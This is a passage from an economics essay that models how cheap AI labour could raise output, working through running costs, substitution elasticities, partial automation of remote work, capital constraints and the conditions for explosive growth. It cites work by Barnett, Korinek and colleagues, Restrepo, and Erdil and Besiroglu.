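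| 0.5 | 1 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 316 | 31.6 | 12.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 2.35 | 2.2 |

Running costs take about 60 percent of gross output in the Cobb-Douglas case with c = 0.1, because labour's share stays at 0.6 and AI supplies nearly all the labour. GDP would lie between the gross and net figures, since national accounts count new chips as investment but subtract the electricity that data centres use.

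By the same rule, firms might not expand labour tenfold even if the chips were available. At σ = 0.5 and a running cost of a tenth of the wage, going from 6.4 to 10 times the labour would add 0.15 to gross output but 0.22 to costs. A further tenfold fall in running cost would raise net output only from 1.7 to 2.2 at σ = 0.5, compared with a rise from 12.7 to 400 under Cobb-Douglas.

When σ is above one, the rule may set no limit on the number of AI workers. At σ = 2, the marginal product of labour never falls below 60 percent of its initial value, however many workers there are. If an AI worker costs less than that, firms gain from every additional one, and something outside the model, such as the supply of chips, has to determine how many they use.

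The actual running cost is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI that does one person's work would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware, the cost of electricity and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. If a worker initially adds $100,000 a year to output and the $15,000 is an annual cost, labour expands 115-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 5-fold at σ = 0.5. If the guess about the brain were ten times higher, the cost would rise to $150,000, more than a worker adds, and firms would use no AI labour. The estimate leaves out robots, and heavy demand for AI could push up the price of computing.

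Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, calculate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by about 27 percent a year between 2013 and 2024. But in their model, halving the price of AI raises US output by only about 1 percent. They treat AI as a small part of the capital stock that works alongside skilled people and equipment, not as additional workers.

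For the next few years, the supply of chips is likely to limit AI labour before running costs do, and while chips are scarce, their owners can charge more than the chips cost to run. With c = 0.1, firms in the Cobb-Douglas case would stop adding AI labour at about 52 billion worker-equivalents in the United States, 1,700 times the 30 million estimated for the end of 2027. At σ = 0.5, they would stop at about 890 million, 30 times the 2027 estimate.

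## What if AI can do only part of the work?

The calculations so far assume that AI labour can do any job. In practice, AI systems can review a contract but cannot rewire a house, and the law reserves some other tasks for people. Human labour in the tasks that AI cannot do then becomes a fixed factor that can cap output even where capital is plentiful.

### Weak links

A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output when the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is below one. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes research as two steps, summarising papers and moving fluids into test tubes. Even if AI summarises every paper in seconds, someone still has to fill the test tubes before there are new results to write about. The article quotes the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who argue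 that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Suppose nine of the insurance office's ten clerks do paperwork and one inspects damaged buildings. AI then takes over all the paperwork at no cost. If every claim requires an inspection, σ is zero. The office still settles 100 claims a day if the nine clerks go home, but 1,000 if they all become inspectors.

Some substitution is usually possible. With unlimited paperwork, the office could study photographs, weather records and past claims closely enough to skip many of the visits. At σ = 0.5, it could settle 1,000 claims a day with one inspector and 10,000 with ten.

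### Two ceilings on output

These figures come from a CES production function that combines many equally important tasks. Labour is the only input, and workers start out spread evenly, with L in each task. Output is then

Y₀ = A · [L^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A · L, with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Now let AI supply unlimited labour to every task except a share f, which stays human. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum. If the displaced workers stay idle, each remaining task still has L workers, and output is

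Y₁ = A · [f · L^ρ]^(1/ρ) = f^(−σ/(1−σ)) · Y₀

This is the same expression as the ceiling with fixed capital, with the human share of tasks in place of capital's share of income. If all the displaced workers instead move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has L/f workers. That multiplies output by a further 1/f:

Y₁ = f^(−1/(1−σ)) · Y₀

| Share of tasks that stay human | σ = 0.2, displaced workers idle | σ = 0.2, all move | σ = 0.5, displaced workers idle | σ = 0.5, all move |
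|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 18 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 316 | 100 | 10,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the second formula and use the 100-fold figure to argue that AI could cause explosive growth even if people still do a tenth of all tasks. They take σ = 0.5 from the range that Knoblach and colleagues found for substitution between capital and labour, but that range may not apply to substitution between different kinds of work.

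Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that unlimited AI labour is a generous assumption. Suppose AI puts ten times as much labour into each automated task as people do today, which would take about 1.5 billion worker-equivalents in the United States. With f = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and all displaced workers moving, output rises 10-fold instead of 100-fold. With a hundred times the labour in each automated task, it rises 53-fold. They add that this argument doesn't itself show that f is below a quarter, although their estimate of the cost of running a human-equivalent AI suggests that f is small.

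The assumption about displaced workers matters as much as σ. A programmer can't become an electrician in a few weeks, but many people could stay in their jobs and spend more time on the parts that AI cannot do. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans's example is a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time to understand what a client wants. This works only as long as clients want more of the lawyer's time.

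AI may also help people with the tasks that remain. Coey points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that models may therefore understate growth if they assume machines either replace a worker in a task or contribute nothing to it. If AI advice made everyone doing the remaining tasks, such as electricians, 1.5 times as productive, both ceilings would rise 1.5-fold.

### An estimate for remote work

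In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett considered what would happen if AI took over all work that people can do from home with a computer and an internet connection. He used GPT-4o, a language model, to label whether each task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, can be done remotely, and checked a small random sample by hand. The model classed 34 percent as remote, which leaves f = 0.66.

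Few whole occupations would disappear. The five most important tasks are all remote in only 13 percent of occupations, so most people who lost work to AI would still have part of their old job.

An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could work entirely from home in 37 percent of US jobs, which pay 46 percent of all wages. Barnett suggests that the two results differ partly because Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do at home during a pandemic, when customers accept lower standards.

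Barnett then combines remote labour R and in-person labour N in a CES function:

Y = A · [0.34 · R^ρ + 0.66 · N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R and N are measured relative to their starting levels. Half of the displaced workers move to in-person tasks, which raises N by 26 percent. AI multiplies R by 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers. The table applies the same formula to a wider range of values than Barnett's two scenarios, which use σ = 0.5 and σ = 10.

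| σ between remote and in-person work | Remote labour × 10 | Remote labour × 100 | Remote labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 31 | 300 |

In Barnett's pessimistic case, GDP doubles. In the optimistic case, which Barnett considers more likely, it grows more than tenfold. Over a decade, doubling would mean growth of about 7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise would mean more than 25 percent a year.

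At σ = 0.5, ten times as much remote labour already brings almost all of the possible gain, so the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of further chips would add very little. Raising σ from 4 to 10 hardly changes the forecast, which depends mainly on whether σ is above or below one.

### Evidence from the pandemic and from skilled labour

In 2020, about a third of US workers switched to working from home within a few months. If remote and in-person work were strong complements, the sudden shortage of in-person work should have reduced output sharply. As an illustration, if a third of all workers moved from in-person work (N) to remote work (R) in Barnett's formula, output would fall by 33 percent at σ = 0.5 but only 2 percent at σ = 10.

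US GDP fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of the fall may have happened because millions of people stopped working altogether. Barnett fitted the function to US data since 2008 and got σ = 12.9, but warns readers to treat the exact number with great caution.

People who switched to remote work mostly kept doing the same tasks in a different place. An accountant who moved from an office to a kitchen table was still doing accounts. The move shows that accounting could already be done remotely, but it doesn't show that more accounting can make up for less bricklaying.

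Barnett recognises this alternative explanation and argues that it leads to the same conclusion, since automating a larger share of tasks would also bring a large gain. But the gain would be much smaller than in his optimistic case. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite an estimate that 60 percent of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic. If AI can do 60 percent of all work and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 2.5 times today's output if displaced workers stay idle and 6.3 times if they all move to work AI can't do, compared with 31 to 300 times in Barnett's optimistic case.

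GDP can also miss a loss of quality. Kording and Marinescu cite research showing that pupils learned less during the lockdowns and that school districts with virtual teaching did significantly worse, so video lessons replaced classroom teaching less well than the GDP figures suggest. Barnett makes a similar point about doctors who saw patients by video.

Barnett also uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour as evidence, because jobs requiring a degree are more often remote. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3. After correction for publication bias, which favours low estimates in this literature, the elasticity was close to 4.

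However, education is a poor guide to which tasks are remote, since surgeons and teachers have degrees but work in person. The skill categories also describe people rather than tasks, and people in different categories can often do the same job. A firm that hires a graduate instead of a school leaver to work in a warehouse has not replaced physical work with remote work. Barnett's model already accounts separately for workers who change tasks, so an elasticity that includes such moves is too high for it.

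Barnett's pessimistic value is the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods, which economists often set at about 0.5. Other goods can't satisfy hunger, but richer households do spend more on better food.

### An elasticity that falls as AI labour grows

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a correct measurement of σ = 10 would not justify the optimistic forecast. An elasticity describes small changes from the present, and it might not stay the same when remote labour grows a thousandfold.

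The reply demonstrates this with an economy that has two industries, accounting and bricklaying. Remote work accounts for 75 percent of the inputs to accounting and 25 percent of the inputs to bricklaying. Neither industry can replace one kind of labour with the other to any useful extent (σ = 0.01), but customers switch between the two products extremely readily (σ = 44). The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of these two figures:

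0.23 × 44 + 0.77 × 0.01 = 10.1

The weight on customers' choices is high at first because the industries use such different mixes of labour. As remote labour becomes abundant, accounting gets cheaper, customers switch from bricklaying to accounting, and the bricklayers take the in-person jobs at accounting firms. Eventually almost no bricklaying is left for customers to switch from, so the weight on their choices falls towards zero and σ for the whole economy falls towards 0.01.

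In this example, in-person work starts with 58 percent of income, and each unit of accounting still needs a quarter of a unit of in-person work, so output can rise to only about 2.3 times its starting level (roughly 0.58/0.25). In another version, accounting needs only 1 percent in-person work and customers are less willing to switch. The starting elasticity is again about 10 (9.56), but output rises 50-fold. A starting elasticity of about 10 is therefore compatible with a gain of 2.3-fold, 50-fold or 300-fold.

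The example shows what is possible, but its numbers are unrealistic. An elasticity of 44 would mean that customers regard a tax return and a garden wall as nearly the same product. Still, the example shows that no measurement from the present economy can establish how output responds to a thousandfold increase in remote labour.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)* also makes several objections to the evidence:

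- The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the ones best suited to it, so the move tells us little about the others. This objection is sound and is enough to rule out 12.9 as an estimate for the whole economy.
- Government stimulus supported GDP, which made remote work look like a better substitute than it was. This is weaker. Stimulus can prevent a fall in spending, but it cannot lay bricks. Without it, GDP would have fallen further for reasons unrelated to substitution.
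- The food elasticity of 0.5 is not a true lower bound, because it comes from a rough guess in a study of inflation policy, and some measured elasticities are close to zero. This is correct but changes the forecast only moderately. If half the displaced workers move, the ceiling falls from 1.9 at σ = 0.5 to 1.3 at σ = 0.
- Barnett counts all tasks as equally valuable, although remote work pays more than average. This raises the forecast. With Dingel and Neiman's 46 percent of wages in place of 34 percent of tasks, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 with displaced workers idle rises from 1.5 to 1.9.

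The low elasticities the reply cites mostly concern goods and services that industries buy from one another. A carmaker can't replace steel with advertising, but that is weak evidence of how far an economy can shift from driving to programming. Both sides rely on proxies, which vary very widely.

| Inputs compared | σ | Used or cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Remote and in-person labour, pandemic data | 12.9 | Barnett |
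| Skilled and unskilled labour, corrected | about 4 | Barnett |
| Similar goods | 2.2 | Kording and Marinescu |
| Different occupations | 0.9 | Kording and Marinescu |
| Products of different industries, for consumers | 0.9 | *Comment on Barnett (2025)* |
| Capital and labour in manufacturing | 0.6 | Kording and Marinescu |
| Food and other goods | 0.5 | Barnett |
| Goods and services that industries buy from one another | 0.001 | *Comment on Barnett (2025)* |

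The figure for occupations fits the question best, since occupations are bundles of tasks and cover both physical and office work. A σ of 0.5 to 0.9 between remote and in-person work seems reasonable. If half the displaced workers move, output rises between 1.9-fold and 7.3-fold for the amounts of remote labour that Barnett considers. The upper end also requires σ to stay at 0.9 throughout a thousandfold increase in remote labour.

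### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu, a neuroscientist and an economist, reach a similar conclusion by dividing the economy differently. Their physical sector includes everything that requires a body or a machine in a particular place, so surgery and classroom teaching belong to it even though they demand a lot of thought. Their intelligence sector covers all work that people can do without being present. Output combines the two:

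Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1−τ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Kording and Marinescu set σ between the physical and intelligence sectors at 0.6, the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range for capital and labour in US manufacturing. They use that range because they regard capital as more like a physical input and labour as more like intelligence. If AI increases the intelligence sector's output, I, without limit while the physical sector's output, P, stays fixed, total output levels off at τ^(1/ρ) · P, where τ is the weight on P. They call this intelligence saturation. For example, better software can reduce the scrap from a car factory to nothing, but after that the factory needs more machines to build more cars.

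The plateau follows from the assumption that σ is below one, and its height depends on the weight τ, which was chosen for illustration. In the baseline, where τ is 0.2, the model's equations imply that unlimited further AI would raise output another 3.2-fold once AI does all intelligence work. With the alternative weights tested, the increase would be 6.9-fold (τ = 0.1) or 1.9-fold (τ = 0.35). The model therefore gives a reason to expect a plateau but not a reliable estimate of its height.

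In Kording and Marinescu's model, workers displaced by AI from intelligence tasks move to the physical sector, where they need tools, vehicles and buildings. Kording and Marinescu use several measures of the share of physical work. About 30 percent of US workers need to use their feet or legs, for example, and 34 percent do no typing. If the physical workforce grows from 30 to 100 percent of all workers and physical capital stays fixed, physical output rises to only 1.7 times its original level with their baseline numbers. The simpler ceiling formula gives 1/0.3, or 3.3 times, which overstates what displaced workers can add in the short run because it ignores the shortage of tools.

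Kording and Marinescu offer several kinds of evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to US growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computing became vastly cheaper. This is good evidence that cheap information processing alone does not make everything else abundant. Their evidence on AI, which includes a 2024 survey in which generative AI saved US workers 1.4 percent of their time on average, is less useful now. The chatbots of 2024 could not carry out long tasks unaided, so the survey does not show how much intelligence can contribute.

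### What happens when no bottlenecks remain

All these ceilings assume that the human share of tasks stays fixed, but it may fall, because a task that holds back the whole economy becomes very valuable to automate. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines gather data as firms use them, and the data makes further automation possible. The economy in this model approaches full automation in the long run if tasks are complements or only weak substitutes. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes simulations, such as those of Jones and Tonetti and the GATE model, in which one of the main assumptions is how quickly the human share falls.

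Restrepo analyses the long run, assuming that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed while everything else grows, either output cannot grow indefinitely or an extra unit of that work becomes infinitely valuable. His examples are producing energy, delivering goods, and providing food and shelter. Supplementary work, called accessory work in his July 2025 draft, can stay at its present level while everything else grows, and its price does not rise without limit. He suggests the arts, hospitality and customer support as examples.

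Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If it did not, the automated tasks would keep growing while the human ones stood still, and the value of each extra hour in the human tasks would rise until it justified almost any amount of computing. After that point, output is linear in computing power. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

Y = a · (Q + H)

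where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and a is a constant.

Output is no longer capped once AI can do all the work. Suppose a unit of output takes one hour of analysis and one hour of nursing. AI needs 1 unit of computing power for the analysis and 9 for the nursing, including controlling a robot. As long as only people can nurse, the number of nursing hours limits output, however much analysis AI can do. Once AI can nurse too, every additional 10 units of computing power produce one more unit of output. These returns don't diminish because the economy no longer has a fixed factor that computing power can't substitute for.

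Whether output reaches a ceiling or keeps rising in a straight line depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks. With σ = 0.5 and displaced workers idle, output can rise at most 100-fold if 1 percent of tasks stay human, but without limit if none do. Supplementary work can stay human without creating a ceiling, so people in Restrepo's model could continue to run hotels and write novels without slowing growth.

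Restrepo's result describes a distant limit and does not forecast what will happen in a particular decade. It requires machines that can do physical work as well as software that can plan it. Kording and Marinescu cite a fall in the average price of an industrial robot from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, which is slower than the fall in the price of AI. Restrepo's model also assumes that the only scarce inputs are human labour and computing power, and he defines computing power broadly enough to include energy where needed.

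### Putting capital back in

The formulas that Erdil and Besiroglu and Barnett use for partly automated work also leave out ordinary capital, so they implicitly let it grow in proportion to output. If capital is fixed, their results measure effective labour, meaning the amount of labour that would produce the same result if AI could do every task. We can put that amount into the production functions from the earlier sections. Under Cobb-Douglas, a 2.3-fold gain in effective labour raises output by a factor of

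2.3^0.6 = 1.65

The table does the same for other cases. It uses a labour share of 0.6, and its last two columns differ in the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

| Case | Gain in effective labour | Output, capital–labour σ = 1 | Output, capital–labour σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work, σ between tasks = 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| The accounting and bricklaying economy | 2.3 | 1.65 | 1.5 |
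| Remote work × 1,000, σ between tasks = 0.9 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| A tenth of tasks stay human, all workers move | 100 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Remote work × 1,000, σ between tasks = 10 | 300 | 31 | 2.5 |

When capital is fixed and the capital–labour elasticity is at its measured value of about 0.5, the range of disagreement over remote work shrinks from 1.9–300 to 1.4–2.5. How fast firms can build equipment then matters much more than whether people keep a third or a tenth of all tasks.

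For the next few years, partial automation may raise output almost as much as full automation would, provided that workers can change tasks. If they move freely, every task can get an equal share of the additional labour until total labour reaches 1/f times its starting level, or 1.5 times with f = 0.66. In the main case for the end of 2027, 30 million AI worker-equivalents in the United States raise total labour to 1.18 times its starting level, well below that limit. Output would rise by 11 percent, the same as if AI could do everything, but about 20 million people would have to switch from remote to in-person work. If nobody switched and σ between tasks were 0.5, output would rise by 8 percent.

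## What if AI labour needs capital that takes time to build?

The calculations so far leave chips and data centres out of the capital stock, so they treat AI workers as costing nothing to add and sharing the existing machines, buildings and vehicles. If a fixed capital stock has to include chips and data centres, firms can add AI workers only by having less of other equipment, and output rises by much less.

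### Two meanings of fixed capital

The size of the difference follows from the formula in which Trammell and Korinek let one stock of capital serve both as ordinary equipment and as robot workers. Erdil and Besiroglu value the US capital stock at $70 trillion for a labour force of 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. Let k be the number of AI workers that this sum would buy. Firms move capital from equipment to AI workers until the last dollar earns the same in both uses. If capital's exponent is 0.4, the result is

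x = 0.6 · (1 + k)

z = 0.4 · (1 + k) / k

Y₁/Y₀ = z^0.4 · x^0.6

where x is total labour relative to human labour and z is the share of capital that remains ordinary equipment. If AI workers arrived free, z would stay at 1 and output would rise by the familiar factor of x^0.6. The table compares the two cases for the same number of AI workers.

| Capital cost of one AI worker | AI workers per human worker | Output gain, AI workers arrive free | Output gain, AI workers replace equipment |
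|---|---|---|---|
| $424,000 | 0.2 | 12% | 2% |
| $150,000 | 1.3 | 65% | 29% |
| $45,000 | 5.3 | 200% | 117% |

If an AI worker costs as much as a human worker's equipment, firms give up a fifth of their equipment to get 20 percent more labour, which cancels most of the gain in output. Firms would not build any AI workers if each cost more than about $636,000.

Firms can't quickly turn a warehouse into a data centre, so they convert capital by letting old equipment wear out and buying chips instead of replacing it. About 5 percent of capital wears out each year, so converting a fifth of it would take four years if firms replaced none of the equipment that wore out.

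Building AI workers out of the existing capital stock reduces the output gain only slightly if there are few of them and each needs little capital. At $45,000 each, the 30 million worker-equivalents estimated for the end of 2027 would take up about 2 percent of US capital, lowering the output gain from 11 to 10 percent. The gain from AI labour depends on how much capital each AI worker needs and how quickly the total stock can grow.

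### A model in which capital responds to AI

In the task model of Korinek and colleagues, the capital stock grows when its owners can earn more from it. The percentage rise in capital is

ΔK = ε · Δr

where Δr is the percentage rise in the rental rate, the annual price of using a unit of capital. Both changes are relative to an economy without AI. The elasticity of capital supply (ε) is zero if capital cannot respond at all, and infinite if a country can borrow as much as it likes at a fixed world interest rate.

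Automation raises the demand for capital more than the cost savings would suggest. When AI takes over a contract review, the whole cost of that review moves from wages to capital, even if the firm saves only a little. In the middle scenario, where AI performs 12 percent of the work, firms would want about 18 percent more capital if its rental rate stayed the same. Roughly a third of that increase is the capital needed to keep pace with higher productivity, and the rest runs the automated work.

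The model also implies that AI workers need a lot of capital. In the middle scenario, AI does an automated job for 64 percent of what a worker would cost. At the model's rental rate of 11.5 percent a year, that amount rents capital worth 5.5 times the annual wage. The average worker uses capital worth 5.8 times the annual wage, so an AI worker in this scenario needs almost the amount assumed in the top row of the table above.

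Erdil and Besiroglu's hardware figures imply that an AI worker needs about a tenth as much capital. The gap is partly because they count only the cost of chips and electricity for an AI that can fully replace a person, while Korinek and colleagues start from field trials, in which savings are smaller because people still have to check and correct the AI's work. Korinek and colleagues' starting values for the saving are about a quarter of the 80 percent that another study estimated from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. With a saving of 80 percent, an AI worker would need capital worth only 1.8 times the annual wage.

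### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues run the model for three scenarios, which share the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and diverge mainly after 2027. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.5 and ε at 3 in all three, and don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects, weighted by wages | 20% | 30% | 50% |
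| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving per instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Capital, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

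GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. A small part of each gain comes from faster research, which a later section covers. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they put the answers into the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

In all three scenarios, AI affects only office, sales, managerial and professional work. Displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and some are still looking in 2030. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario. If wages in the affected occupations fell fast enough to keep nearly everyone employed, the GDP gain would be 36.6 percent instead of 32.4 percent.

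### Why so little remains when capital is fixed

Growth accounting divides a rise in output into three parts:

growth of Y = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of K) + (labour share × growth of L)

The contributions to output growth add up to the total when growth is measured in logarithms. In the substantial scenario, output rises by 8.0 log points (a log point is close to 1 percent for small changes). TFP contributes 3.1, additional capital contributes 5.4 and higher unemployment subtracts 0.5. In the extreme scenario, TFP contributes about 13 log points and capital about 21, while unemployment subtracts about 5. Most of the gain in both scenarios comes from building more capital.

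If neither capital nor labour can grow, the last two terms are zero and only the TFP gain remains, which is about 3 percent in the substantial scenario. The exact equations give a slightly smaller GDP gain of 2.4 percent, with ε at zero and full employment. The growing demand for capital raises its rental rate by about 21 percent and lowers wages by 10 percent, so each automated task saves less than it would at the old prices.

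The same formula can't be used for the extreme scenario without a further check. Firms keep an automated task on capital only as long as

Δr − Δw ≤ a

where Δr and Δw are the changes in the rental rate and the wage, and a is AI's cost advantage at the old prices, all in logarithms. In the substantial scenario with fixed capital, the left side is 0.30 and a is 0.45, so firms have no reason to change their minds. In the extreme scenario the left side would be 1.14 and a is only 0.80. AI would have become more expensive than the workers it replaced.

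Firms would then hand tasks back to people until people and AI cost the same. When the model allows this, firms return about three in ten of the automated instances, and GDP rises by 5 percent. Korinek and colleagues report a TFP gain of 13 percent for this scenario, but they value AI's savings at prices that would no longer hold, so their figure is a poor guide to output when capital is fixed.

### How much capital can the economy add by 2030?

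Korinek and colleagues repeat the substantial and extreme scenarios with other values of ε. The table gives their results below a top row taken from the calculation above, which assumes fixed capital and full employment.

| Elasticity of capital supply (ε) | Substantial: capital | Substantial: GDP | Extreme: capital | Extreme: GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.4% | 0 | +5% |
| 1 | +9.3% | +6.4% | +33.5% | +21.3% |
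| 3 | +13.8% | +8.3% | +56.3% | +32.4% |
| 6 | +15.7% | +9.1% | +67.1% | +37.2% |
| Unlimited | +18.2% | +10.0% | +82.2% | +43.3% |

In the substantial scenario, moving from fixed capital to ε = 1 adds more to GDP than moving from ε = 1 to an unlimited supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, the two steps add about the same amount to the logarithm of GDP. The most important thing for a forecaster to know is therefore whether capital can respond within the period.

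The value of 3 is based on a study of household saving by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, whose estimate corresponds to a long-run ε of about 6. Korinek and colleagues halve that figure because saving takes decades to adjust fully. They acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but defend it by arguing that investors around the world finance computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build.

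The capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so raising it by 13.8 percent takes extra investment of about half a year's GDP. The 56.3 percent rise in the extreme scenario takes almost two years' GDP, most of it after 2027. These amounts are very large compared with what Western countries have typically saved, which is around a fifth of their output each year, and most of that saving goes to replacing worn-out equipment.

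Smaller investment booms would lead to smaller GDP gains. If the United States invested an extra 5 percent of GDP in each of the three years before 2030, beyond replacing worn-out equipment, capital would grow by about 4 percent, and GDP in the substantial scenario would be 4.4 percent higher than without AI. With an extra 10 percent of GDP a year, which would be extraordinary, GDP in the extreme scenario would rise by about 10.5 percent, a third of the published figure. Both calculations assume full employment.

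This objection is weaker if AI workers need less capital than the model assumes, as they would if AI saved much more on each task. But a gain of 32 percent by 2030 requires both very capable AI and an investment boom larger than any the United States has seen in peacetime.

### How output rises as capital catches up

Over longer periods, higher output itself pays for more capital. Suppose AI multiplies labour by x once, the AI workers arrive free, and people go on saving the same share of income. Capital wears out by 5 percent a year, the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, and saving is just high enough to have kept capital at 3.5 years of output. Under Cobb-Douglas with a labour share of 0.6, capital then follows

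(K_t/K₀)^0.6 = x^0.6 − (x^0.6 − 1) · e^(−0.042t)

where t is the number of years since labour rose, and K_t/K₀ compares capital with its path without AI. The table gives output after a tenfold rise in labour, again compared with no AI. Its last column solves the same problem with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.5.

| Years after labour rises tenfold | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
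|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Eventually | 10 | 10 |

The ceiling of 2.5 that applies at σ = 0.5 disappears once capital can grow. In the long run, ten times the labour works with ten times the capital and produces ten times the output, whatever σ is. A low σ still matters for decades because it limits output at first, which leaves less income to invest.

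These figures depend on land and other natural resources being unlimited, which the next section discusses, and on the saving rate staying constant. But scarce capital would earn a much higher return, so people might save more, and money would come in from abroad if other countries had any to spare.

### When firms can also buy more AI labour

In the previous calculation, labour rises only once. If firms can use part of their output to build more AI workers and more equipment, both inputs can keep growing.

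Hanson worked out an early version. Output in the simplest model depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. Before machines can replace people, labour grows only as fast as the population. After that, investors can buy labour in the form of computers, so its exponent of 0.25 moves to an input whose price halves every two years. The growth rate g in the two periods is

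before: g = (0.010 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

after: g = (0.010 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The 0.010 is general technical progress, 0.015 is population growth and 0.347 is the annual fall in the logarithm of computer prices. Growth rises because falling computer prices now affect 27 percent of the inputs instead of 2 percent. The smaller denominator also means that each gain in output pays for more of the inputs that produce the next gain.

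The result depends on computers getting cheaper. If their price stopped falling after machines had learned to do all human work, the second formula would give growth of 0.010/0.23, or 4.3 percent again. If prices halved every 2.5 years, growth would be 37 percent. Growth would also accelerate if people kept some jobs. If human labour kept an exponent of 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

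The 45 percent figure overstates growth in the first years, when chip factories and power lines are still under construction, because the model assumes that capital appears instantly and never wears out. The model's decreasing returns to scale bias the figure downward.

### The cost of an AI worker and 30 percent growth

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap AI workers must be for the economy to grow by 30 percent a year, which they call explosive growth. They use a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour exponent of 0.7 and, unlike Hanson, assume constant returns to scale. Growth can then continue without technical progress or a further fall in prices.

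Their derivation has three steps. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on AI workers, which cost c dollars each, and on ordinary capital. Growth is fastest in the long run if 70 percent of investment goes to AI workers, the same as labour's exponent. Fitting the function to US output, employment and capital in 2019 then gives

g = 1262 · s · c^(−0.7)

Setting g to at least 0.3 and solving for c gives the condition for explosive growth:

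c ≤ s^(10/7) · $150,000

At a saving rate of 0.2, an AI worker may cost at most about $15,000, which matches Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate from 2023 hardware prices. At ten times that cost, growth would be 6 percent.

The $15,000 appears too low for this purpose. It comes from dividing the price of a chip and its electricity by the computation it performs over three years, which gives the cost of an AI worker for one year. The relevant cost in the model is that of adding a worker to the stock, which is about $45,000. According to the same paper, the price of a given amount of computation halves every 2.5 years. On that trend, the $45,000 falls to about $18,000 by the end of 2026, if electricity costs per computation fall at the same rate. The faster decline of 27 percent a year from an earlier section would give about $16,000. Both figures are projections from 2023 prices, and a shortage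 of chips could keep actual prices well above them.

A chip that lasts three years also has to be replaced, but the formula ignores wear. Including it changes the equation to

(g + δ_L)^0.7 · (g + δ_K)^0.3 = 1262 · s · c^(−0.7)

where δ_L is the share of AI workers that wears out each year and δ_K is the share of other capital. The table uses a saving rate of 0.2, and its last column sets δ_L to a third and δ_K to 5 percent.

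| Cost of one AI worker | Growth if nothing wears out | Growth if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000, the original figure | 30% | 9% |
| $45,000, full cost at 2023 prices | 14% | none |
| $18,000, projected for the end of 2026 | 27% | 6% |
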